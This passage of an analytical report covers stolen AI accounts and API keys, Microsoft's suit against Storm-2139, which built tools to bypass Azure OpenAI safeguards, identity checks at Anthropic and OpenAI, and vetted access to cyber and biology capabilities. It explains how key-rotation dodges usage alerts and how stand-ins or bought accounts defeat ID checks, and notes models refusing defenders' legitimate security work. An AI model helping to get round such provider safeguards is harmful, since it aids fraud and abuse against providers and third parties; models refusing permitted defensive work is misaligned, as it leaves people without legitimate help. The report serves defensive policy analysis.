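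A higher price could mean that more people want stolen accounts, that thieves are obtaining fewer of them, or that providers are shutting them off faster. These explanations predict different changes in the market:

| Cause of the higher price | Number of accounts sold | How long each account works |
|---|---|---|
| More demand | Rises | No direct change |
| Fewer successful thefts | Falls | No direct change |
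| Faster shut-off by providers | Could rise or fall | Falls |

Shutting off stolen accounts faster leaves fewer working ones for sale, which pushes their price up, but it also makes each one less useful to a buyer, which pushes the price down.

An attacker's cost of access depends on both the price of an account and how long it works. If the price doubles and accounts last half as long, a day of access costs four times as much. If the price doubles but accounts also last twice as long, the daily cost stays the same.

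An average price can also rise because sellers offer more premium subscriptions, even if no type of account has become more expensive. Stolen access becomes more valuable when AI companies raise their official prices, which Okta says is happening.

Google's observation about demand makes the first explanation the most likely, and there is little sign that thieves have run short of accounts or keys. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that Google also found a server managing over 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for AI and cloud services. But we can't be sure why prices rose without figures for how many accounts criminals sell and how long those accounts work.

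Some buyers still get access cheaply. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) describes a reseller that offers unlimited use for about $60 a month and, Google believes, relies on stolen keys.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Microsoft sued to stop an earlier group of resellers. In late July 2024, it discovered that someone was using customers' API keys to make prohibited content with its Azure OpenAI Service, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. The thieves had collected the keys from public websites.

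Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. Some members built tools to bypass the service's safeguards, and others sold access to the tools. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the group produced thousands of harmful images, including fake sexual images of celebrities. Three of the ten original or newly identified "Doe" defendants apparently used the stolen access without making anything that broke Microsoft's content rules.

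In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in federal court in Virginia, and the court let it seize a website the group depended on. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) says that after the filings became public in January, suspected members wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. In February, the company named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had dropped its claims against a fifth person, in Illinois, to avoid complicating a possible criminal case, and it said it was preparing referrals to law enforcement.

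Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* says that seizing the group's domains cut off its income, the only result Microsoft has reported since. The page lists no arrest, judgment or sentence in this case. Microsoft would probably have mentioned one if it had occurred, since the same page reports arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt in two other cases.

The lawsuit let Microsoft act against the resellers without closing the accounts of the customers whose keys they had stolen. Microsoft also claimed that it had a "powerful deterrent impact", but the members' quarrels are evidence only that the lawsuit alarmed them, not that anyone stopped stealing keys.

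### Limiting what a thief can do

A spending cap limits the bill a thief can run up with a stolen account or key. If a company normally spends $200 a day on a model and sets a daily cap of $500, a thief who uses the rest can add at most $300 a day to its bill, or $6,300 over three weeks. Without a cap, losses can be far larger. According to David, Google reported that some victims were charged more than $100,000 in a single day and that some victims' losses reached $1 million.

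A spending cap does less to protect the people the thief attacks, because $300 may buy all the help the thief needs that day. The cap can also interrupt the owner's business, since the company's software stops working once the thief has used up the allowance.

Customers can also restrict a key to certain network addresses, so that the provider rejects requests from anywhere else. This would make a key copied from public code useless to most thieves, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who had broken into the company and was working from its servers. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes attackers who did this so that their traffic appeared to come from the victim.

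Limiting a key to one purpose reduces the damage further. A customer-service chatbot's key has to let it send requests to a model, but not create other keys or turn on new services. Mitchell describes an attacker who used an exposed GitHub token to enter a company's cloud account, switch on AI services and request more computing power. The token might have been of little use to the attacker if its permissions had been narrower.

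Short-lived credentials expire before a thief can use them for long. A program can work with tokens that last an hour or less and request new ones as needed. To request them, it needs a longer-lived refresh token, which the customer must store securely because malware can steal that too. If the ShinyHunters affiliates had copied only a one-hour token, they could not have kept using it for three weeks.

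A newer method ties a session token to one device, so a copy won't work on another computer. Chrome has supported this on Windows since March 2026, but each website must also add support. Okta expects it to help considerably once more websites adopt it. An earlier protection, which encrypted sensitive data in Chrome, delayed infostealer developers only briefly.

Repeat authentication means asking users to prove again that they control the account, for example with a passkey when a session moves to a new device or before someone raises the spending limit. This is less work for honest users than a second passport check. Software that runs unattended can't complete these checks, so API keys need the other limits.

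Alerts can catch a thief who gets past these defences. If a key is normally used to answer customers' questions in French during office hours, using it to probe other companies' websites at night should trigger an alert. The provider can then ask the owner whether the activity is theirs. It couldn't do this with the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account, which had no innocent owner.

Switching between keys, as the hacktivist did, makes such alerts less reliable. Suppose an attacker makes 10,000 requests a day through one key whose owner usually makes 1,000. Daily traffic on that key rises to 11,000. If the attacker spreads the requests over 50 such keys, each receives only 200 more, a 20% increase that a busy day could explain. To detect the attack, the provider would have to notice what the requests were for, or that similar ones were arriving through many unrelated customers' keys.

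### Who pays when these defences are missing

The customer usually receives the bill. In April 2026, a software architect was charged $25,000 for usage he had not authorised, according to Kirk. Okta mentions an AI testing organisation that lost $600,000 in credits through a stolen key. Such a loss could ruin a freelancer, though a large company may survive it. If the provider waives the charge, it pays for the computing power itself.

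Some providers now log users out and remove their payment cards when they detect this kind of abuse. That limits the bill, though it may interrupt an honest customer's work. OpenAI and Anthropic also let customers cap spending on their keys, but an optional cap protects only those who set one. A low default cap would protect inexperienced customers too, and businesses that needed more could raise it after authenticating again.

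When an attacker uses a stolen key to break into other systems, the harm extends beyond the key's owner. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a hacking tool for sale on a criminal forum that runs on stolen keys, so one victim pays for attacks on others. The party members whose records the hacktivist stole had no say in how the keys' owners protected those keys.

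## Passport and selfie checks at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI now ask some users, but not all, for a government ID and a selfie. Identity checks do little to stop a thief who takes over a real customer's account, but they are a bigger obstacle for someone who keeps opening accounts under invented names.

### How the checks spread

OpenAI first introduced identity checks for developers. In April 2025 it launched a process called Verified Organization, which gave API customers access to its more advanced models after someone from the organisation presented a valid government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). OpenAI accepted only physical documents, and each could verify only one organisation every 90 days, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (2026). OpenAI said it aimed to prevent unsafe use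 while keeping advanced models available to developers in general.

Anthropic added limited identity checks to Claude in April 2026. It hired Persona, a San Francisco company that verifies identities for other businesses. On 8 June, Anthropic published a new privacy policy, which took effect on 8 July. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, the policy has a new category called Verification Data, which covers ID documents, selfies and measurements of the user's face. The policy applies to Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans but not to its business products, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

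On 17 June a ChatGPT user posted a screenshot of a prompt asking for an ID and a live selfie video. Wallstreetcn took this as a sign that OpenAI was extending identity checks from flagged accounts to ordinary users. A single screenshot is weak evidence, because it doesn't show why OpenAI asked this user or how many others it asked. OpenAI's age checks can also require an ID and a selfie.

Both companies have since added checks on businesses. By late August, Anthropic was asking people who verified for an organisation to give its legal name, address and registration number as well as their own ID. In October, OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* required a business check, an identity check or both, depending on the product. Each person could verify only one account or organisation, and further attempts could lead to blocked access.

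OpenAI also "occasionally" asks other users for ID to confirm that they are eligible for its services, according to its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*. OpenAI makes no exceptions and does not list what prompts a request.

### One check, step by step

For an individual using Claude, a check works roughly as follows:

1. Claude displays a verification prompt. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists three occasions for this: when someone tries to use certain capabilities, during "routine platform integrity checks", and for other safety and compliance reasons.
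2. The user photographs a passport, driving licence or national identity card. They need the physical document, because Anthropic rejects photocopies, screenshots and IDs stored on a phone.
3. The user may also have to take a live selfie, which is meant to show that a person is present and not just a picture of one.
4. Software reduces the face on the document and the face in the selfie to sets of measurements, called templates, and compares them.
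5. The user passes or fails. Someone who fails can try again several times and then ask Anthropic for help.

In June, Anthropic estimated that this usually took under five minutes.

The face comparison produces a similarity score, so somebody has to decide how high a score counts as a match. A higher threshold rejects more honest people who have aged since their passport photo or own a poor camera, but a lower one accepts more people who merely resemble the photo.

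Persona holds the ID and selfie. Anthropic can view them through Persona's system, for example to review an appeal, but says it does not copy the images or use them to train its models. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps them, but a spokesperson did not immediately tell TechCrunch how long that is (*Anthropic says Claude may want to see your ID*, 2026). Roblox, another Persona customer, says its users' images are deleted immediately after processing.

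In the June version of its help page, Anthropic promised that Persona would delete the data within the limits Anthropic had set. The late August version omits that sentence and refers to "fraud prevention partners" where the earlier one named only Persona. The changes may be just editing, but users still can't tell from the page when their passport photo will be deleted.

Deleting ID data immediately would protect privacy best, but it would make a banned person harder to recognise. A company could compromise by deleting the image and keeping a hash of the document number. Because ID numbers are short, someone who stole a list of ordinary hashes could recover the numbers by trying every possibility. To prevent this, the company would have to mix a secret key into each hash and store the key separately.

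### When honest people fail

Passing the check doesn't guarantee access. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer said they passed Persona's check on 8 August 2025 but OpenAI still denied them access, without giving a reason or a chance to retry. OpenAI lists verification as only one condition for using some products, so it may have refused on other grounds.

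Another developer used a Taiwanese identity card in Chinese for an account with an English name. In *Requesting Staff Assistance* (May 2026), the developer reported that the check found a mismatch and locked, leaving no way to try again with a passport. The forum user ryanlldridge submitted a screen capture of an ID instead of a photo of the physical card. A reply on the forum explained that a rejected attempt can make an organisation ineligible to try again. These complaints are evidence that honest people get stuck, but they don't show how often.

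OpenAI does not manually override results or explain individual decisions, and it offers retries or appeals only in some cases. But people who fail keep whatever access they already had.

Allowing more attempts helps honest users and impostors alike. Suppose an honest person fails one attempt in ten, and a false identity passes one attempt in ten:

| Attempts allowed | Honest people who never pass | False identities that pass |
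|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 27% |

The example assumes each attempt is independent. In practice, someone with a blurry photo can take a better one, but someone whose name is in the wrong alphabet will fail every time. A human reviewer could help that person without giving every impostor two more tries.

### Checks for age

Both companies also check ages, sometimes with the same documents and the same vendor. An age check only has to establish whether someone is old enough, so the company doesn't need to know their name or how many accounts they have.

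OpenAI began using software to predict ChatGPT users' ages in January 2026. According to Wallstreetcn, the software bases its prediction on how long the account has existed, when and how its owner uses it, and what age they gave. An adult whom the software mistakes for a teenager gets a version of ChatGPT with extra protections. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, they can remove these protections by verifying their age through Persona, and OpenAI then stops predicting their age.

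Some places require an age check by law. According to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?*, users in Italy who miss the deadline for the check can lose access to their account until they complete it. OpenAI receives only the age-related information it needs from Persona's age checks, not the ID or selfie.

That is better for privacy, but it makes an age check almost useless to OpenAI against ban evasion. A 30-year-old malware developer would pass honestly on every new account, and OpenAI would have no document number to link the accounts.

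Anthropic's privacy policy puts both kinds of check under Verification Data. It allows the company to collect an ID number and a face template as well as a simple result, depending on the method. Someone who agrees to prove their age may want to know which method will be used, since one could reveal much more than another.

### How many Claude users have to show ID

Anthropic has described its identity checks as rare. In April 2026, a spokesperson quoted in Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) said the checks applied to "a small number of cases" with signs of fraud or abuse. In June, Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic wrote that they applied to a "small subset of users" whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned. He wrote that the check was part of the appeals process and was unrelated to the company's newest models.

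The Miami Herald pointed out that the help page's wording is broader, since a "routine" check doesn't require suspicious activity. But that wording predates June. A user's Diffchecker comparison of two versions, *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*, shows the same list of triggers in both. The main change was to the instructions for appealing a ban, which fits Shihipar's account of an update to appeals on 17 June.

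But Anthropic had published the privacy policy nine days before that update, and the policy covers more than appeals. It allows the company to use verification data when creating and managing accounts, investigating fraud and abuse, and dealing with security problems. It seems most likely that Anthropic checked few people in June but gave itself permission to check many more.

Anthropic would not give TechCrunch a number, but even a small subset of users could be a lot of people. If Claude had 30 million monthly users, checking one in 200 would mean asking 150,000 people for their passports.

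Many users objected to the new policy. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* quoted a summary of a Reddit discussion that called the community "overwhelmingly against" the policy. The summary is poor evidence of what Claude's users in general think, because AI wrote it and people who comment on a privacy policy are more likely than most to dislike it.

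Some of the anger was about Persona. One of its investors is Peter Thiel's co-founded firm Founders Fund, which has also invested in Anthropic. Persona's chief operating officer had earlier said that Thiel has no role in running Persona. Discord, a chat platform, chose Persona for age checks earlier in the year but quickly reversed the decision after users protested.

In October, several Russian passport holders complained that Anthropic had suspended their accounts after ID checks. One was a paying subscriber in New Zealand, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason, and it may have had other grounds. If it was, Anthropic used the passports both to confirm who these customers were and to suspend them for their nationality, although a Russian passport doesn't show that its holder lives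 in Russia.

*Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, by the market research firm Forrester, argues that checks make sense for high-risk uses but not for simple questions, such as a fan asking about a team's strategy. Forrester also expects that some users may leave for other providers. Some commenters on the ChatGPT screenshot proposed switching to models that run on their own computers. The people who leave will include privacy-minded customers as well as criminals.

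### Checking a flagged account instead of banning it

An ID check used as Shihipar described can spare some honest people a ban. Suppose Anthropic flags 10,000 accounts as probably farmed, and 1,000 of them belong to honest customers. Suppose also that 20% of these customers refuse to hand over a passport, 5% of the rest fail the check, and 5% of the 9,000 farmed accounts pass.

| Response to the flag | Honest customers who lose access | Farmed accounts that survive |
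|---|---|---|
| Ban all 10,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Ask all 10,000 for ID | 240 | 450 |

In this example, 200 honest customers lose their accounts because they refuse the check, and only 40 lose them because of errors in it. Better face-matching software would therefore help less than giving reluctant customers another way to show they are genuine, such as a long payment history.

The check works here because the flag is about whether a real person is behind the account, and an ID can help answer that. It would be much less useful for an account flagged over threats of violence. The Tumbler Ridge attacker could have proved her identity, and her messages would have been just as alarming.

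### What the ban totals say about mistakes

Anthropic's own figures give some idea of how many people bans affect. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) covers the second half of 2024, and Anthropic has published totals for each half-year since:

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Appeals per 1,000 bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 33 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 51 |
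| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 36 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 35 |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and appeals rose about as fast. If nearly all the additional bans had hit farmed accounts whose owners didn't care about losing them, appeals per ban should have fallen. Either many of the newly banned users wanted their accounts back, or account farmers had begun to appeal in bulk.

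Reversals rose much faster. Anthropic reversed a little over one in every 1,000 bans in the second half of 2025, about the same rate as a year earlier, and nearly four in every 1,000 in the first half of 2026. It may have made more mistakes, become more willing to admit them, or got better at reviewing appeals.

Reversals reveal only the mistakes that somebody appealed and Anthropic then recognised:

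**wrongful bans = wrongful bans reversed ÷ (share of wrongly banned users who appeal × share of those appeals that succeed)**

Suppose all 42,000 reversals in the first half of 2026 corrected real mistakes. If half of wrongly banned users appealed and 90% of those appeals succeeded, there were about 93,000 wrongful bans, or 0.8% of all bans. If a tenth appealed and half of those appeals succeeded, there were 840,000, or more than 7%. Both guesses fit the published figures, so the true error rate could be low or quite high.

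A reversal doesn't prove that the original ban was wrong, either. Some guilty users may give a convincing explanation or get a second chance.

The totals can't yet show whether ID checks reduce mistakes, because they end in June, a week before the new privacy policy took effect. Later totals won't count successful checks, because a flagged customer who passes one and keeps the account appears in neither the bans nor the reversals.

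### How the wrong person can pass

A check can give a misleading result in several ways:

| What happened | Is the document genuine? | Does the face really match? | Whose name is on record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user forged a document with their own photo | No | Yes | An invented or stolen name |
| The user borrowed a lookalike's document | Yes | No | The lookalike's |
| The user paid someone to take the check | Yes | Yes | The paid person's |
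| The user bought the account after the check | Yes | Yes | The seller's |

Better document inspection could catch a forgery, and better face matching could catch a lookalike. Neither would help when someone pays a stand-in to take the check or sells the account after passing it, because the check works correctly in both cases.

In *To verify an organization account appears to be as good as impossible*, another discussion on OpenAI's forum, one participant wrote that anyone could get somebody else to verify for them, so the check on organisations mostly made life harder for honest developers. Verification by someone else is harder to stop for organisations than for individuals, because a company normally has one person verify on behalf of everyone else.

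A provider can ask for another selfie, for example when an account is used from a new country or suddenly used for different work. Anyone paying a stand-in to pass the check would then have to keep that person available for as long as the account lasted, which costs more than hiring someone for five minutes. Honest customers would also have to repeat the check.

### What a false identity would have to cost

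As with phone verifications, failed attempts add to the cost of each success. If false identities sell for $20 each, getting one accepted costs $200 on average when one in ten passes, and $40 when half do. A provider that catches more fakes can therefore make access more expensive even if sellers don't raise their prices.

Whether that price stops anyone depends on what they gain from an account. A buyer who acts for profit will pay for a false identity only up to this limit:

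**highest worthwhile price = value gained from the account before a ban − other costs of the account**

The two credit-farming figures below come from the earlier example, in which a farmer resells each dollar of credit for 20 cents. The other three are hypothetical budgets.

| Buyer | Highest price worth paying |
|---|---|
| Farmer collecting a $5 credit | $0.50 |
| Farmer collecting a $100 credit | $17.50 |
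| AI lab willing to spend $10 million on 24,000 accounts | About $420 |
| State hacking group with $500,000 for 500 accounts | $1,000 |
| Fraud ring that takes $3,000 from victims per account and has $500 in other costs | $2,500 |

If each identity that passes the checks costs $40, both kinds of credit farming lose money, but the lab, the hacking group and the fraud ring continue. At $500, the lab would have to increase its budget or get more out of each account, while the hacking group and the fraud ring could still afford it.

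Well-funded buyers can also reuse a false identity across providers. If the same documents work at both OpenAI and Anthropic, the cost per provider falls by half. A state may not need to buy documents, since it can issue genuine passports in any name.

Price therefore matters most when abusers earn a little from each of many accounts. It is less likely to deter someone like the Tumbler Ridge attacker, who needed only one replacement account, though they might not know where to buy a false identity or might be afraid to try.

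### What an imperfect check adds

A provider that compares document numbers can block a banned user's passport, but the user may be able to return with a driving licence, which has a different number. Comparing names and dates of birth would catch this, but it would also mistake some people for a banned user with the same name and date of birth.

Comparing faces avoids the problem of multiple documents but creates a larger problem of false matches. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers once in every million comparisons. That error rate is excellent for comparing one selfie with one passport. But if the provider compares each new customer with a million banned faces, an honest customer has about a 63% chance of matching at least one. A search that large would need much more accurate software, or people to review the matches.

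Any such list would also start out short, because the users behind most of the 11.4 million accounts Anthropic banned in early 2026 had probably never shown an ID. A user who abandons an account when asked for one leaves no document behind.

OpenAI lets each person verify only once, so an operator needs a new identity for each verified account. This limit protects only the products that require verification, because the operator can still open unverified accounts for everything else. It also inconveniences freelancers who manage accounts for several small clients, since they can verify only one of them.

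Finally, the check can give the police a lead, though the name may belong to a paid stand-in or a victim of identity theft. Anthropic's new privacy policy allows it to share personal data with the authorities when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm or deal with illegal activity. The previous policy already allowed disclosure to protect someone's safety. On its help page, however, Anthropic promises to share verification data with outsiders only when the law requires it. The new policy and the help page don't make clear which rule would apply if someone with a verified account threatened an attack.

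## Vetted access to cyber and biology capabilities

Vetted access lets a provider keep ordinary use open and check only the customers who want its most dangerous capabilities. These customers have to show who they are, whom they work for and what they plan to do before the provider relaxes its safeguards for them. Anthropic and OpenAI both run such programmes for cybersecurity, and Anthropic also has one for biology.

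In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders want much of the same help, as in BlueDot Impact's example of the bank. A security team may need an exploit, code that takes advantage of a software flaw, to find out how serious the flaw is. If a model refuses to write exploits for anyone, defenders lose a useful tool. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates.

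Giving defenders earlier or fuller access than attackers is usually called differential access. How tightly a developer restricts a model depends on what the model can do. The developer can promote a weak model to everyone, because attackers would gain little. It can offer a stronger one to a wide range of approved defenders and monitor their use. If a model could give criminals the hacking ability of a national intelligence agency, the developer can refuse access by default and admit only a few defenders. The best candidates maintain software that many others depend on and can protect the model from theft. Hospitals and schools may need the help badly but lack the staff to use it safely.

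A defender first applies, giving evidence of identity, affiliation and purpose. The provider then authorises particular people to use particular capabilities. When they log in, it authenticates them to confirm that they are the people it approved.

Vetted access would not have stopped the Tumbler Ridge attacker and would hardly have hindered the ScopeCreep developer, because both used capabilities that providers offer to everyone. Vetting helps only when the harm depends on a capability that is not generally available.

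### Anthropic's restricted models

In April 2026, Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

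Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing in early June. It wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. About a week later, the company released Fable 5, a public version that passes risky requests to a weaker model.

Anthropic has kept this division. Fable 5.2, which is open to the public, and Mythos 5.2, which is not, are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Vetting therefore determines which safeguards apply to a customer.

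Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for three levels of access, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Attacking systems with permission, writing exploits | Testing power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers |
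| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Individuals show a government ID, sometimes with a selfie, and describe their security work. Organisations give their registration details and confirm that they have protections such as two-factor authentication. For Red Team Access, they also need background checks on staff and evidence of expertise. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can document recent work. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government.

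Most of this evidence shows that applicants are competent and that somebody can hold them responsible. It is weaker evidence of their intentions, especially for individuals, whose stated purpose may be hard to check. All three levels include Mythos, so an individual with a passport and a plausible description of their work may face fewer limits when using Anthropic's most capable model, public or restricted. They still can't use it for everything a professional attacker would want, because Defense Access doesn't cover developing exploits.

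Approval for cybersecurity leaves the biology safeguards in place. Life scientists have to apply through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program.

### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In August it divided access into two levels under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue relaxes the safeguards on some general-purpose models. Daybreak Red, which only organisations can apply for, also gives access to models that OpenAI has trained for hacking.

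Individuals who want Blue must pass a government ID check. OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of their device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device they use at login to prove the account is theirs.

Red access unlocks far more help with advanced hacking than Blue access. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of advanced hacking requests with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a Red model, completed 95.0%. Blue may still help with the more routine work it is designed for, but an individual who passes an identity check gains almost no extra help with these advanced requests.

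OpenAI rated the hacking ability of GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it offered in August, as "High". In November it released GPT-6 Cyber, which it rated "Critical", the next level up, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* (2026). Red customers need separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI is now relying on vetting and monitoring to limit misuse of a model it considers more dangerous.

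### Monitoring and removal

Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from Mythos models for 30 days by default to look for misuse, though it exempts some organisations. OpenAI also monitors Daybreak customers. According to *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI added account-security requirements for GPT-6 Cyber and made the model check in with the company more often when someone requests high-risk work.

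Monitoring is easier when there are few users and each has stated a purpose. If 1% of users trigger a warning each month, a service with 10 million users has 100,000 cases to review, while a programme with 20,000 approved users has 200. The programme's reviewers can also compare each case with the work the user described.

Both companies try to stop thieves from using approved accounts. Anthropic requires customers to replace API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will stop accepting long-lived keys even for Defense Access. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for three weeks. A seven-day limit would have shortened that period unless they could also steal the replacement key.

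Under OpenAI's contract for organisations, customers may not share their access and must report suspected misuse immediately. OpenAI can suspend them at its sole discretion without a refund, and they must cover certain costs if misuse of their access harms someone else. Individuals can lose Daybreak access if they no longer have a suitable security key on their account. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its rules.

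Vetted access can be much harder to replace than an ordinary account. If Anthropic removed a small testing firm from Red Team Access, the firm couldn't return with just a new email address. Its owners would need another company at least a year old, two certified testers and proof of recent work. But replacing individual access may take only another person willing to show a passport and describe a security job.

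Losing access is just as serious for honest customers who are removed by mistake. OpenAI removed some individuals from Blue after correcting a technical problem in its verification process. It apologised and asked them to reapply, without guaranteeing approval. It did not say whether the problem had let in people who should have failed verification.

### What evidence exists

Neither company has published how many people applied for these programmes, how many it rejected or how long applicants waited. Neither has reported whether any approved users misused their access or how many it removed. The lack of reported misuse is weak evidence that none occurred, because the companies might not announce it.

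The size of the programmes is only roughly known. OpenAI's April expansion covered thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to TestingCatalog's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for GPT-5.4 Cyber*. By June, Anthropic had opened Mythos Preview to more than 200 companies and governments.

Applicants' experiences vary. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved that afternoon. Another researcher reported on OpenAI's forum that Anthropic approved them instantly but OpenAI refused them, even after they passed its ID check (*“Trusted Access for Cyber” Failing Verification despite Persona Success*). Quick approval helps honest researchers but leaves little time to investigate applicants. Anthropic says its Red Team reviews are taking longer than two weeks because of high demand.

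There is better evidence that the restricted models can help defenders. OpenAI told Johnson that GPT-6 Cyber had found at least 81 new flaws in the Firefox browser and written exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, and that the software's owners had patched them all. These results show what the model can do, but not how much approved customers have achieved with it.

### Vouching for biologists

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes relying on research institutions to identify trustworthy users of AI tools that design proteins and other biological molecules. These tools could help someone develop a medicine or a weapon.

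Feldman and colleagues argue that filters can't reliably tell dangerous uses of biological design tools from legitimate ones. A user can get around a list of forbidden words. Other filters compare a design with the genetic sequences of known pathogens, so they can miss a dangerous design that resembles none of them. Software also can't reliably predict from a sequence whether the result would be toxic or cause disease. Feldman and colleagues conclude that the company hosting the tool should consider whether it trusts the user as well as whether the output looks dangerous.

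Their plan has three tiers:

1. **Institutional vouching.** A researcher applies through a university, company or other research institution. It confirms their identity, role and purpose, and the host decides which institutions to trust. More dangerous tools require stronger evidence of oversight.
2. **Output screening.** Software compares each design with known threats. The host can hold a suspicious result until a person reviews it.
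3. **Behaviour monitoring.** The host looks for patterns that don't fit the declared research, such as repeated suspicious results. A person decides whether to suspend access.

A scientist developing a flu vaccine might design something that resembles part of the flu virus. Screening would flag it, but a reviewer could see that it fits the declared project. If someone studying human mitochondria produced the same design, the reviewer would have reason to ask why.

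The plan still has some of the weakness of filters. The second tier may fail to flag a completely new threat, and the third tier partly depends on the second tier's warnings. Protection against the novel designs that worry Feldman and colleagues most would then rest largely on the institution's judgement of the researcher.

Their case against filters is also less convincing for chatbots, because users often explain their aims in ordinary language. One such explanation, in a grant application, led Anthropic to the covert research platform described earlier. Someone with a dangerous aim can leave it out, but the provider usually still has more to judge than a string of genetic code.

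### How far an institution's word goes

A university can judge a biologist better than an AI company that has only checked a passport. The university has usually checked the biologist's qualifications, and colleagues see their work. Many institutions also have committees that review dangerous experiments. Feldman and colleagues point out that most designs are useless until somebody tests them in a laboratory, so requiring an affiliation should exclude few people who could use the tools productively.

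But institutions choose staff mainly for their ability, and a malicious employee may behave normally for years. The university also can't see what the researcher asks the tool to do. Feldman and colleagues make the host responsible for monitoring those requests, but admit that slow, careful misuse by an insider would be hard to detect.

An institution might also honestly vouch for dangerous work. The researcher mentioned earlier who planned to adapt a bird flu virus to mammals might have had a real job and a supportive employer. The employer could confirm that the project was genuine, but the host would still have to decide whether to help.

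The proposed penalties could discourage institutions from reporting suspected misuse. If an institution repeatedly vouches for people who misuse a tool, all its researchers may lose access. This gives it a reason to check applicants carefully, but also to keep quiet when it suspects someone. Hosts could reduce that problem by treating institutions more leniently when they report their own mistakes.

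A longer list of trusted institutions gives more honest researchers access, but it also makes it more likely that an institution will vouch for a dangerous person. If each institution has a one-in-1,000 chance of doing so each year, the host should expect one such case every ten years with 100 institutions and five a year with 5,000. The host could limit its riskiest tools to a short list of institutions and offer safer ones more widely.

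States can also create front institutions, as Feldman and colleagues acknowledge. A government agency could likewise register a cybersecurity firm, hire certified testers and wait a year. Vetting is more useful against people who lack the money or patience to build a convincing organisation.

### Researchers and countries left out

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lets individuals apply for its higher access levels, although independent researchers can find serious flaws. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and US export controls temporarily interrupted access to Mythos 5. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) listed OpenAI's partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea and EU institutions. The list included no poorer countries, though they also have important systems to protect.

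One answer is to let institutions sponsor outsiders. Under Feldman and colleagues' plan, a university could vet an independent biologist and take responsibility for their work. They also suggest treating a refusal to sponsor someone as a sign of risk, which would be unfair to a researcher who has no contacts or whose local university doesn't want the paperwork.

Smaller organisations can also benefit without using a restricted model themselves. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes approved security companies that use its models to serve customers without giving those customers access. A hospital could get its systems tested this way without securing a powerful hacking tool, but it would need to find and pay one of these companies.

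OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced $1 billion for subsidised access, training and support in the US and abroad. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* promised $35 million in credits for open-source security. These subsidies don't help researchers who are ineligible because of their country or because they have no employer.

Patches for widely used software also protect people who have no access to Mythos. Early restrictions on sharing findings from the model reduced this benefit. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic loosened those restrictions in May, amid complaints from lawmakers and others that smaller organisations could be at a disadvantage.

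### AI companies as gatekeepers

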